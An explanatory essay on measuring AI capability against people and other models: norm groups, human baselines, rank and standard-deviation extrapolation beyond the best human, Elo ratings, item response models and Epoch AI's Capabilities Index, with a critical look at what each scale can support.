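GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, but the share of people ahead of it rises from 10% in OpenAI's claim to 32%, then 38%, then about 52%. The last figure is slightly uncertain because Martínez gives the 48th percentile in his text and the 45th in his table. He also reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. Those researchers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Whether or not the essay grades are right, the people who took the February exam are a poor norm group for a claim about lawyers, because so many of them were retaking it.

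The norm group also affects comparisons between two systems. Suppose a newer system scores 20 points more than an older one on such an exam. If all candidates' scores have an SD of 40 points, the gain is 0.5 SD. Scores vary less among those who passed, and if their SD is 20 points, the same gain is 1 SD. Anyone who states a gain in SDs therefore has to name the group whose SD they used.

### Collecting a human baseline

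*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how to collect a human baseline for general cognitive ability. People should do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The sample should be large and representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real work draws on knowledge people gain through schooling. A claim about lawyers or programmers would need a sample from that profession.

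Many published baselines fall well short of this. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* cites a 2025 review that found baselines that used small or convenience samples, gave people and models different sets of questions, or reported results without stating their uncertainty.

Whether a system beats everyone in a sample depends heavily on how many people took part. In a normal distribution, the best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 SD above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 SD, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9 SD. An assessor can therefore make it easier for a system to beat every participant by recruiting fewer people. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their highest mark and note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Estimating even the 99th percentile requires a large sample, since only two people in a group of 200 are above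 it.

The system is also a source of uncertainty, because a language model can give very different results when it repeats the same task. Burnell and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty for every ability, so that readers can tell whether a difference between two systems is meaningful.

### Counting ranks past the best person

Greenblatt starts with rank order to measure systems that outperform the best person. Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. He assumes that every tenfold step is worth about the same, at least within the top quarter of a profession. A system ten times better than the best engineer would then exceed that engineer by as much as the best engineer exceeds the 10th best. Another way to picture such a system is as the best engineer across ten Earths, each with its own engineers.

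When a system is ranked against people, "twice as good" means that half as many people are ahead of it or, once nobody is ahead, that it matches the best person from two Earths. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if ability in a profession of 2 million people follows a bell curve, the best person from two Earths is typically only about 0.13 standard deviations better than the best from one.

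### Standard deviations past the best person

The alternative is to keep counting SDs. The table uses Greenblatt's example of a profession of 2 million people.

| SDs above the median | Rank | Rank improved by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | |
| 1 | about 320,000 | 3 |
| 2 | about 45,000 | 7 |
| 3 | about 2,700 | 17 |
| 4 | about 63 | 43 |
| 5 | just above the best person | 110 |
| 6 | best of about 500 Earths | 290 |
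| 7 | best of about 400,000 Earths | 770 |

Each additional SD improves a system's rank more than the one before.

Greenblatt considers how much AI systems would improve with more effective compute, the computing power needed to reach the same performance without better algorithms. For each tenfold increase, he guesses that developers could run three times as many copies of a system at 1.25 times the speed and make each copy better, either by a factor of 20 in rank or by about 1.2 SD. He describes the SD figure as perhaps a bit above 1 SD "with huge error bars".

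Most of Greenblatt's support for a figure near 1 SD comes from language models. GPT-4 had roughly 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and its gains on exams ranged from 0.5 SD on the SAT, an American college admission test, to 1.9 SD on a calculus exam. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about 1 SD better than the previous model in competitive programming and on a mathematics exam for school pupils. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was plausibly similar.

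Evidence from human brain size suggests larger gains. People whose brains are one SD larger, or about 12% by volume, have IQs about 0.3 SD higher on average. It takes about 20 such steps to multiply volume by ten, which gives 6 SD of IQ. Greenblatt's range is 2 to 6 SD, depending on how one converts brain volume into compute. He gives more weight to the record of machine learning, because he expects automated AI research to roughly continue that trend, at least at first. He also notes that 6 SD may be too high, since brain size may correlate with other things that affect IQ, such as age and genes. The estimate extrapolates a correlation among people to a brain ten times the normal size.

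AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th best human player to slightly above the best. It gained perhaps 1.9 SD with less than three times the compute, which works out to about 4 SD for ten times as much. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and Greenblatt thinks the figure might be nearer 1 SD if the program could not search through possible moves while playing. His estimates differ by a factor of about six, and most of the data come from systems that were still within the human range.

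### Where the two models part

The rank model and the SD model give similar results near the top of the human range and very different ones far above it. Let *n* be the number of tenfold increases in effective compute and *a* a constant that sets the pace. The share of people who are still ahead of the system is

10^(−*an*) in the rank model, and roughly 10^(−(*an*)²) in the SD model.

Every step in the rank model divides the share by the same number, while every step in the SD model moves the system an equal distance along the bell curve. Because the curve's tail falls proportionally faster further out, each SD step divides the share by a larger number than the last.

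Suppose a system matches the 10th best person in a profession of 2 million and then gets six tenfold increases. In the rank model, it improves by a factor of 20⁶, or 64 million, and matches the best person from about 6 million Earths. That is a gain of about 3 SD on the bell curve. In the SD model, it gains 7.2 SD and ends up, in Greenblatt's rounded figures, 11 SD above the median, which matches the best person from more than 10²¹ Earths.

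Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall, but he expects rank order to be more accurate around the level of the best people, because AI systems have passed through that range more slowly than the SD model predicts. Above that level, he thinks rank order predicts progress that is too slow. His example is the best Go program that anyone could now train with a very large budget. He guesses that it would have a thousand to a hundred million times the effective compute of the first programs to beat the best human player, and he expects it to easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

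At a factor of 20 per step, the rank model needs about seven tenfold increases to reach a billion Earths, which is near the upper end of his range. His example therefore counts against the rank model, but only to the extent that we trust a guess about how a hypothetical program would perform against imaginary players.

### The gap between the median professional and the best

*AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the gap between the best humans and the median professional as a unit. An AI counts as superintelligent if its lead over the best humans is twice that gap at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition needs only an interval scale, and it does not imply that a superintelligence is twice as capable as the best human.

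For AI research, the AI Futures Project spells out how to compute the gap. One imagines an unlimited supply of researchers, drawn from parallel Earths, finds the AI's percentile among them, and converts the percentile into SDs with the bell curve. If *s* is the number of SDs above the median, the AI qualifies when

*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × (*s*(best) − *s*(median)).

Since the median is at zero, the AI has to be three times as many SDs above the median as the best person. This threshold depends on the size of the group. The best of 2 million people is about 5 SD above the median, which puts the threshold near 15 SD. The best of 1,000 researchers at a company is only about 3.2 SD above it, which puts the threshold below 10 SD. The AI Futures Project deals with this in its general definition by fixing the population. Its "median professional" is the person who would be in the middle if everyone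 who took the SAT had trained for the job.

Greenblatt uses the same unit to forecast progress. In his example, the best few researchers at an AI company are 4.5 SD above the median of a field of 2 million, and the company's median employee is 1.5 SD above it, so the gap between them is 3 SD. If AI systems take two years to cross that gap and then make five more years' worth of progress at the same rate, they gain another 2.5 gaps, or 7.5 SD. The result is sensitive to the starting rate. If the systems crossed the gap in one year, but AI help had already tripled the pace of research, then crossing it took three years' worth of ordinary progress, and five more years' worth would add only about 1.7 gaps, or 5 SD.

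There is little evidence for the size of the gap. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the group estimates the gap mostly by surveying other people, and estimates how fast AI will cross it by looking at other fields where AI has already crossed a similar one. He calls both estimates very uncertain. The surveys cover research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. By the group's definition, someone with five times as much research taste gets five times the value from the same computing power.

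Value per unit of computing power can double, unlike a position on a bell curve. But to convert gaps into value, a forecaster has to assume how value grows beyond the best person. Suppose the best researcher gets four times as much value as the median one, and call the distance between them one gap. If every further gap multiplies value by four, an AI two gaps above the best researcher gets 16 times as much value as that researcher. If every gap adds the same amount instead, the AI gets 2.5 times as much as that researcher.

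### A scale for the whole world

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* rates questions by how rare it is, in the whole world's population, to answer them correctly. If a share *p* of all people would succeed, the level of the question is

*L* = −log_B(*p*),

where *B* is the base of the logarithm. With *B* = 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and so on. A system's level depends on the questions that it can handle, with separate scales for abilities such as reasoning, attention and knowledge. The scale passes the last living person near level 10, because there are about 8 billion people and level 10 stands for one in 10 billion.

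Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's people. The paper starts from published results on school tests (PISA and TIMSS), a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR, a two-minute reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench, which 189 British and American residents took. It then uses language models to extrapolate. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in PISA could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The model is given the question, this success rate and a description of the pupils, and is told to estimate what share of the world's people would succeed, considering age, schooling, forgetting and health.

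To check the method, the researchers gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants or people from one country, and asked them to estimate the success rate of the whole sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup gave an average error of about 7 points, so the extrapolation helped. On TIMSS, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates, so the extrapolation seems to have made the ordering of those questions worse.

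This check also covers only the step from part of a sample to the whole sample. The step from the sample to the world is much larger, and no data exist to check it. Very hard questions are also a problem, because only one person in 100,000 can answer a question at level 5. Even in the largest ICAR group, which has about 145,000 people, we would expect only one or two to succeed.

The paper also tested whether each level makes success ten times rarer, as the rubrics for rating the questions had assumed. The best-fitting multiple, or base, was about 32 for volume (how long a task takes), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. A base of 32 implies that fewer than one living person would be expected to succeed above about level 6.6, while a base near 1 means that people succeed at higher levels almost as often as at lower ones. Until someone recalibrates the levels,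 level 4 in attention is therefore a very different achievement from level 4 in comprehension.

The paper treats its levels as a ratio scale. Such a scale allows a change of base, which only multiplies every level by a constant, but a change of population can alter the ratios between levels. Suppose that only the third of humanity with some particular schooling can answer any of the questions on a topic. If the assessor takes these people as the norm group, every *p* triples and, with a base of 10, every level falls by about 0.5. Systems at levels 2 and 4 move to 1.5 and 3.5, so the better one goes from twice the other's level to about 2.3 times.

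The choice of population is debatable. The paper acknowledges that counting the whole world includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which can make "human level" easier to reach than it would be with a baseline of healthy, educated adults like the one Burnell and colleagues recommend.

### Reading rarity as IQ

IQ is a more familiar way to express rarity. Because IQ scores follow a normal distribution by definition, any rarity can be converted into an IQ, even one too extreme for any test to measure. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* does this with mathematics contests. It divides the number of Americans who reach each level per year by the number of people born in the US in a year, about 4.1 million.

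| Achievement | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math-IQ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME, a national exam | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 |
| Place in the US olympiad team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 |
| Gold medal at the olympiad | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 |
| Perfect score at the olympiad | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 |

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for people under 20. AI systems reportedly earned all 42 points on its problems in July 2026, and the Canary Institute concludes that they have a Math-IQ of at least 177.

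The arithmetic is right, since one in 8 million is about 5.2 SD above the mean. But the rarity is a doubtful measure of ability, because most of the 4.1 million people never enter such contests, so the count also depends on how many people try and train. Team places are also rare because each country may send only six contestants. If the US could send twelve, the Math-IQ assigned to a team place would fall from 170 to 168 without any change in anyone's ability.

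The choice of norm group matters much more. In 2026, seven of the 666 contestants got full marks, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. If the contestants are the norm group, about 1 in 95 people gets a perfect score, and the same conversion gives an IQ of 135 instead of 177.

IQ points also compress large errors in the count. If ten times as many Americans could earn a perfect score, given the training and a place in the team, the Math-IQ for a perfect score would fall from 177 to 171. That six-point drop is as large as the difference between the gold medal and the perfect score in the table, and therefore between the leading AI results of 2025 and 2026. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) gives the 2025 score of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as 35 points out of 42. The 2026 score of 42 is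 1.2 times as high, but the number of lost marks fell from seven to zero, so a ratio of errors would be infinite. These comparisons are also between scores on different problems.

There is also some doubt about the grading. The Canary Institute states that two systems, Huawei's Celia and dots-note 3.0 from Xiaohongshu (the Chinese social media company also called RedNote), got full marks under the same official grading as the contestants. NDTV's source for both scores is the companies' own announcements, and its source for how the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions is Xiaohongshu. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report, describes both results as officially graded and adds that four other perfect scores came from an investor's private test, in which AI agents marked the answers. Until the organisers publish the AI results, the official grading is best reported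 as a claim by the companies.

### Output, human limits and uneven skills

Even a well-measured rank doesn't show how much more the better performer achieves. Usain Bolt ranks first among billions of people, yet he runs only about twice as fast as someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres. The gap may be larger in research, where Greenblatt thinks the best research scientist at an AI company gets much more out of the same computing power than the median one. To turn a rank into a multiple of output, an assessor has to measure how output grows across several ranks of people. Extending that trend beyond the best person is risky because, as Greenblatt points out, the benefits of more ability might fall off just past the human range, with no sign of it among people.

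Human variation also has a limit, which Greenblatt puts at around 7 to 9 SD above the median without aggressive genetic engineering. A system at 11 SD would therefore be better than any person who could exist without it. He suggests treating further SDs as a continuation of whatever makes some people better than others. This is coherent, but nobody can check such a figure by testing people, and it depends entirely on the assumption of a normal distribution, which was only an approximation even within the human range.

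Finally, an AI system's skills often vary much more than a person's. In Martínez's figures for GPT-4, its overall percentile on a single exam described neither half of the exam well. Among the July candidates, it was at the 86th percentile in multiple choice and the 48th in essays, a difference of about 1.1 SD. Among those who passed, the difference was about 1.5 SD.

Burnell and colleagues therefore propose a separate percentile for each of ten mental faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. They consider a system that beats the median on all ten likely to do well in many real situations. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would pass this test. The true share is larger because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, but a typical adult would still fail. A system that passes may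 still be worse than nearly half of the sample at the one faculty a particular job requires.

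## Ratings from contests and scales fitted across many tests

Two systems can play each other however far both have passed human level, so contests don't require a norm group or assumptions about hypothetical people. Ratings turn the results into numbers. Analysts use the same mathematics, with test questions in place of opponents, to build scales that compare language models across dozens of benchmarks.

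### Winning odds and rating points

Arpad Elo, an American physicist, designed the best-known rating system for chess. It predicts a player's score against an opponent from the difference between their ratings *R*, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. If a player rated 2,000 meets one rated 2,120, the formula gives the weaker player an expected score of one third. A win counts as one point, which is two-thirds of a point more than expected. If the organisers multiply this difference by 10, the winner gains about 7 rating points and the loser drops by the same amount.

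In the Bradley-Terry model, which underlies the Elo rating, every player has a positive strength *s*. A beats B with probability *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B), so the odds of A winning are the ratio of A's strength to B's. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points. Doubling the strength therefore always adds 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120 points.

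| Rating lead | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 120 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 241 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 |

Here, "twice as strong" means having twice the odds of beating every opponent. If a player's strength doubles, even odds become 2 to 1 in its favor, and odds of 1 to 10 become 1 to 5. Strength is a ratio scale of winning odds because it has a true zero, the strength of a player who always loses.

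The rating itself is only an interval scale, so having twice the rating means nothing. A player rated 200 has odds of about 1.8 to 1 against one rated 100, while a player rated 2,800 has odds of more than 3,000 to 1 against one rated 1,400. If a chess federation added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, every prediction would stay the same, but the higher-rated player in each pair would no longer have twice the other's rating.

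The model also assumes that odds multiply. If A has odds of 10 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 10 to 1 against C, then A should have odds of 100 to 1 against C. This allows a rating list to compare systems that have never met, but the assumption doesn't hold for every kind of contest. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, A could reliably beat B, B could reliably beat C, and C could reliably beat A. All three could end up with the same rating, and the model would then predict even chances in every game.

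### Chess after the grandmasters

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. In 2006, the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2, with two wins and four draws. Scoring two-thirds of the points corresponds to a rating lead of 120, but six games are too few to establish such a lead, and one of Deep Fritz's wins came because Kramnik overlooked an immediate checkmate.

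Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, asks how someone in 1970 would have measured progress in chess programs. Mac Hack VI, a program of the time, won some tournaments but was much weaker than grandmasters, so grandmasters could have graded its moves. Manheim thinks this method would have ranked programs well for decades. It would have stopped working by the late 1990s, because grandmasters don't always choose the winning moves, and their grades would have been meaningless about ten years after that.

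A grader who is worse than the player can even reverse the ranking. Suppose a grandmaster finds the best move in 80% of positions and marks any move that differs from their own as a mistake. A program that copies the grandmaster scores 100%, while a program that always finds the best move scores 80%. Playing against the programs doesn't help much either, because, according to Manheim, a grandmaster who loses every game can't necessarily tell whether the winner is slightly or vastly stronger.

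Games between engines can distinguish the two. Manheim credits these games with showing that programs did not become far better than the best grandmasters until about a decade after Deep Blue. But if engines play only one another, their results determine only the differences between their ratings, not the level of the whole list. Someone has to choose that level, or tie it to human ratings through games between engines and people. A rating of 3,500 on an engine list is therefore not automatically 700 points above a grandmaster's 2,800 on a human list.

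### Draws, unbalanced openings and handicaps

The best engines mostly draw, because a player generally wins from the usual starting position only if the opponent makes a serious mistake. If the better of two engines wins 2 games out of 100 and draws the rest, it scores 51%, which gives it a lead of just 7 rating points. Even that lead may be luck, since if two equal engines played only two decisive games, a given engine would win both a quarter of the time.

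Draws also change what the odds refer to. Deep Fritz scored two-thirds against Kramnik with two wins, four draws and no losses, so its ratio of wins to losses was infinite. Four wins and two losses would have given the same score and the same 120-point rating lead, because the rating lead reflects the share of match points and not the ratio of wins to losses.

Starting games from lopsided positions makes the difference between engines easier to see again. The two engines play each position twice, swapping sides, so neither benefits overall. The better engine can pull ahead by winning from the good side and drawing from the bad one. If it does this in 20 of 50 pairs of games and the engines split the points in the rest, its score rises to 60%, a lead of about 70 rating points. The measured gap is ten times as large as before, though the engines are the same. The choice of openings affects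 how far apart the engines appear to be, just as the mix of easy and hard questions does on a test.

Handicap games can measure the gap between opponents of very different strength. The stronger side starts without a pawn or a knight, or gets less time to think, and the organisers increase the handicap until the two sides score equally. They can use this method to compare two engines that would both beat any person in every normal game. The engine that can give a larger handicap and still score equally is probably better.

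A handicap in pieces mostly ranks players rather than measuring the gap between them, because nobody has shown that a knight is worth a fixed number of pawns in every game. It also tests a slightly different skill. An engine that starts a knight down has to create positions where a fallible opponent is likely to make mistakes, while an engine that assumes perfect replies may evaluate the position as lost.

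A time handicap gives a real multiple. If a new engine with 30 seconds per move scores 50% against its predecessor with 60 seconds, the new engine needs half the time to play equally well. This holds for that hardware and level of play, and the factor may differ at longer time limits.

### Whether 1,000 to 1 means 1,000 times better

Ratings work so well in games because being good at a game is nearly the same as being likely to win it. If A's odds of beating B at chess are 1,000 to 1, A is 1,000 times as strong as B in the Bradley-Terry sense, though it would still be strange to call A 1,000 times better at chess.

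One reason is that the odds depend on the length of the contest. If A has odds of 2 to 1 of beating B in a single game without draws, A's odds of winning a best-of-81 match are about 1,000 to 1. The multiple rises from 2 to about 1,000 even though neither player has changed. Luck has the opposite effect, so in a game with dice, the better player's odds in a single round can stay close to even.

Much of an engine's advantage over people also comes from never making a gross mistake. A player who avoids gross mistakes can win almost every game while finding only slightly better moves than the opponent in most positions. Avoiding them is part of playing chess well, but the odds of winning depend almost entirely on it.

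Very high odds are also hard to observe. After 1,000 wins and no losses, the data are compatible with any odds above about 330 to 1, including infinite odds. A figure such as 1,000 to 1 is therefore usually calculated from a chain of more closely matched opponents, and its accuracy depends on the assumption that odds multiply along the chain.

Most work has no rules that decide who won. Websites such as LMArena rate language models by showing users two answers and asking which is better. Experts' blind comparisons of professional work can produce the same kind of rating. In these ratings, a doubling of strength means twice the odds of winning a vote, and the votes depend on what the voters can recognise. Manheim gives the example of a system that finds a cancer no doctor can see on the scan. Unless someone checks what later happened to the patient, the system's correct answer counts as an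 error.

### Questions as opponents

Chess websites also rate puzzles, treating each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle. A puzzle's rating falls when a player solves it and rises when a player fails. With enough attempts, players and puzzles end up on the same scale.

Psychologists who design exams reached the same equation independently and call it an item response model, an item being a test question. In its simplest form, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

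1 / (1 + e^(*b* − θ)).

This is Elo's formula in different units, with one unit of ability equal to about 174 rating points. A given gain in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, which is the same property that makes strength useful.

Real questions differ in how sharply they separate slightly better candidates from slightly worse ones, because some depend more on luck or unrelated knowledge. Test designers therefore usually add a slope for each question. The model then fits the data better, but a given gain in ability no longer multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question.

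### How Epoch AI builds its index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this to language models, treating each benchmark as a single large question. Epoch AI turned their method into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

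*C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

The method can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one, so the harder one is 2 units more difficult. Model B has taken only the harder one and scored 50%, so it is 2 units more capable than A, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the easier one. The real calculation covers all models and benchmarks at once and finds the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

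Linking tests in this way extends the range of the scale, since a chain of overlapping benchmarks can rank models that are years apart.

The ECI now uses a Bayesian calculation that also gives a range of plausible values for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The same page compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, an older version of the logic puzzles in Google's claim. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but very different slopes. The table adds the formula's predictions for a model at 167, the score Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

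| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Expected score at ECI 167 | 85% | 99% |
| Errors divided by, from 150 to 167 | 2.7 | 26 |
| Odds multiplied by, from 150 to 167 | 3.9 | 36 |

The same 17 points multiply the odds by about 4 on WeirdML and by about 36 on ARC-AGI. Doubling the odds therefore takes nearly 9 points on WeirdML and just over 3 on ARC-AGI. In chess ratings it takes 120 points against any opponent, whereas in ECI the number differs for every benchmark.

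Epoch AI's data also shows how ECI scores correspond to actual results. A small version of GPT-5 with an ECI of about 139 solved 8% of the FrontierMath problems, and a somewhat larger version with an ECI of 142 solved 19%. The larger version also scored 78% on a mock AIME, an American school mathematics exam.

### Why 167 is not 11% more than 150

The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Somebody has to choose a zero and a unit before the calculation can give definite numbers.

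Ho and colleagues gave an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. With those choices, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4 scored 1.60. Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This made GPT-5's score more than fifty times as large, although its capability had not changed.

If Epoch AI had instead put the two anchor models at 30 and 50, a model now rated 167 would be rated 67, 34% more than GPT-5. With anchors at 0 and 20, it would be rated 37, 85% more than GPT-5. All three versions of the scale predict the same benchmark scores, so none of the percentages measures how much better the model is than GPT-5.

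Ratios of differences, however, do not depend on the choice of anchors. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5 by 17 points and GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 20, so the more recent advance is 85% as large as the earlier one. An interval scale supports no stronger comparison than this, and the comparison is valid only if equal intervals on the scale represent equal differences in capability.

The measured differences are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so its lead over GPT-5 could be anywhere from about 1.5 to more than 8 points. A quoted score also needs a date, because all the scores are calculated jointly and new results can change existing ones. An undated page on Globaia, a website that reuses Epoch AI's data, puts the leading model at 174.

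### What fixes the size of a step

Critics of such scales object that the equal steps come from the assumed curve, not the data. On an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, rises from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% each equal one unit of capability. If one instead assumes that scores rise in a straight line with capability until they reach 100%, the second and third rises are worth only 65% and 31% as much as the first.

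Ho and colleagues tried such a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%. It predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-curve did. Its *R*² (the share of variation that a model explains) was 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the S-curve, although two other statistical criteria favoured the S-curve. Scores alone therefore give little reason to prefer one set of intervals to the other.

The choice of curve matters less for the index as a whole than for a single benchmark, because most of the information about a model comes from tests on which it scores in the middle, where the two curves nearly agree. Changing the curve would probably leave the broad upward trend intact, but it might change how two small gaps compare.

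A more serious problem is that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. Without this assumption, one could stretch any part of the capability scale, redraw each benchmark's curve to match, and get the same predictions. The data would then determine only the order of the models. School testing has a similar problem when statisticians link tests for different age groups into one scale, because the linking method can affect whether children seem to learn faster or slower as they grow up.

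People design new benchmarks to separate current models, since a test that all of them pass or all of them fail is of little use. A test that separates models more sharply should get a steeper slope, which the calculation can correct for if all curves have the same shape. The calculation can't correct in the same way for a change in what the tests cover.

Suppose that models gain 3 units a year in reasoning and 1 unit a year in everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 2 units a year. If new benchmarks then raise the weight of reasoning to three-quarters, the index rises by 2.5 units a year, and progress appears to have sped up by a quarter even though models are improving no faster in either area. Many recent benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers have worked on most.

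Ho and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding information. The newest benchmarks probably appear harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. The formula also doesn't account for faulty questions.

A single number also hides differences between developers. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software test that OpenAI later audited, and worse on GeoBench, which tests recognising places from images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (multi-step tasks), and older question-answering tests. It also places groups of people on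 these scales. On scientific knowledge, models have passed every human group, though according to the essay this may reflect breadth of recall more than an ability to do science. On fluid intelligence, they have probably passed average people but not experts. Four of its ten runs reached a somewhat different solution, which moves the projected dates for overtaking people by months or years.

### Epoch AI's case for equal steps

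Epoch AI agrees that absolute ECI values are meaningless, but it calls the scale linear and says that a 10-point rise should "in theory" be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It does not claim that other things people care about rise in proportion to the index. It also warns that highly specialised models can get low scores, and that some models may look better than they are because developers optimised them for particular benchmarks.

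The case for informative intervals depends mainly on how stable they are. Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times with random selections of benchmarks. The median estimate of the leading models' rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year on the original scale, close to the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the anchor benchmark also made little difference.

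They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to well-known tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers had advertised than on other benchmarks, which is about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a difference nearly as large, so this one could be due to chance.

The index also predicts results that were not used to build it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that each model can complete half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between a model's score on the index and the logarithm of this length for about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. A scale with badly distorted intervals would probably not predict this well, unless METR's measure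 were distorted in the same places.

The argument from how impressive a step feels is weaker. In an extended analysis, Ho and colleagues put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, but they note that many people found the later step less impressive. This mismatch may be because people had got used to the models released in between, or because few old scores exist for GPT-3. If users' impressions need this much correction, they can't confirm that equal steps are equally impressive.

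### What a steady or faster trend supports

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Other models improved by 6 points a year.

A steady rise in the leading models' ratings lets benchmark designers estimate how long a new test will remain useful. A model's expected score goes from 20% to 80% over about 35 points of the scale on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, the leading models should cover that range in about two and a half years on a test like WeirdML and in about 11 months on one like ARC-AGI.

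When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's task length. If that relation held, a steady gain of 14 points a year would mean that task length grew about sevenfold every year. The same models would then follow a straight line on the index and a steep exponential in task length, so the straight line doesn't show that capability itself grows linearly rather than exponentially.

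A claim that progress has sped up requires more of the scale, because it compares steps between old models with steps between new ones, measured largely with different tests. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and advises caution with estimates from before 2023. Ho and colleagues found a similar change, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just below the threshold of 2 they had set. When they tested the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

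Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures and finds an acceleration in three of them: ECI, METR's task lengths and a combined index of mathematics tests. It finds none in the fourth, WeirdML. These measures are not fully independent. The mathematics index consists of benchmarks that also contribute to ECI, and METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, could also favour reasoning models. Epoch AI reports an acceleration of 90% in ECI and 40% in METR's measure, where it started six months later.

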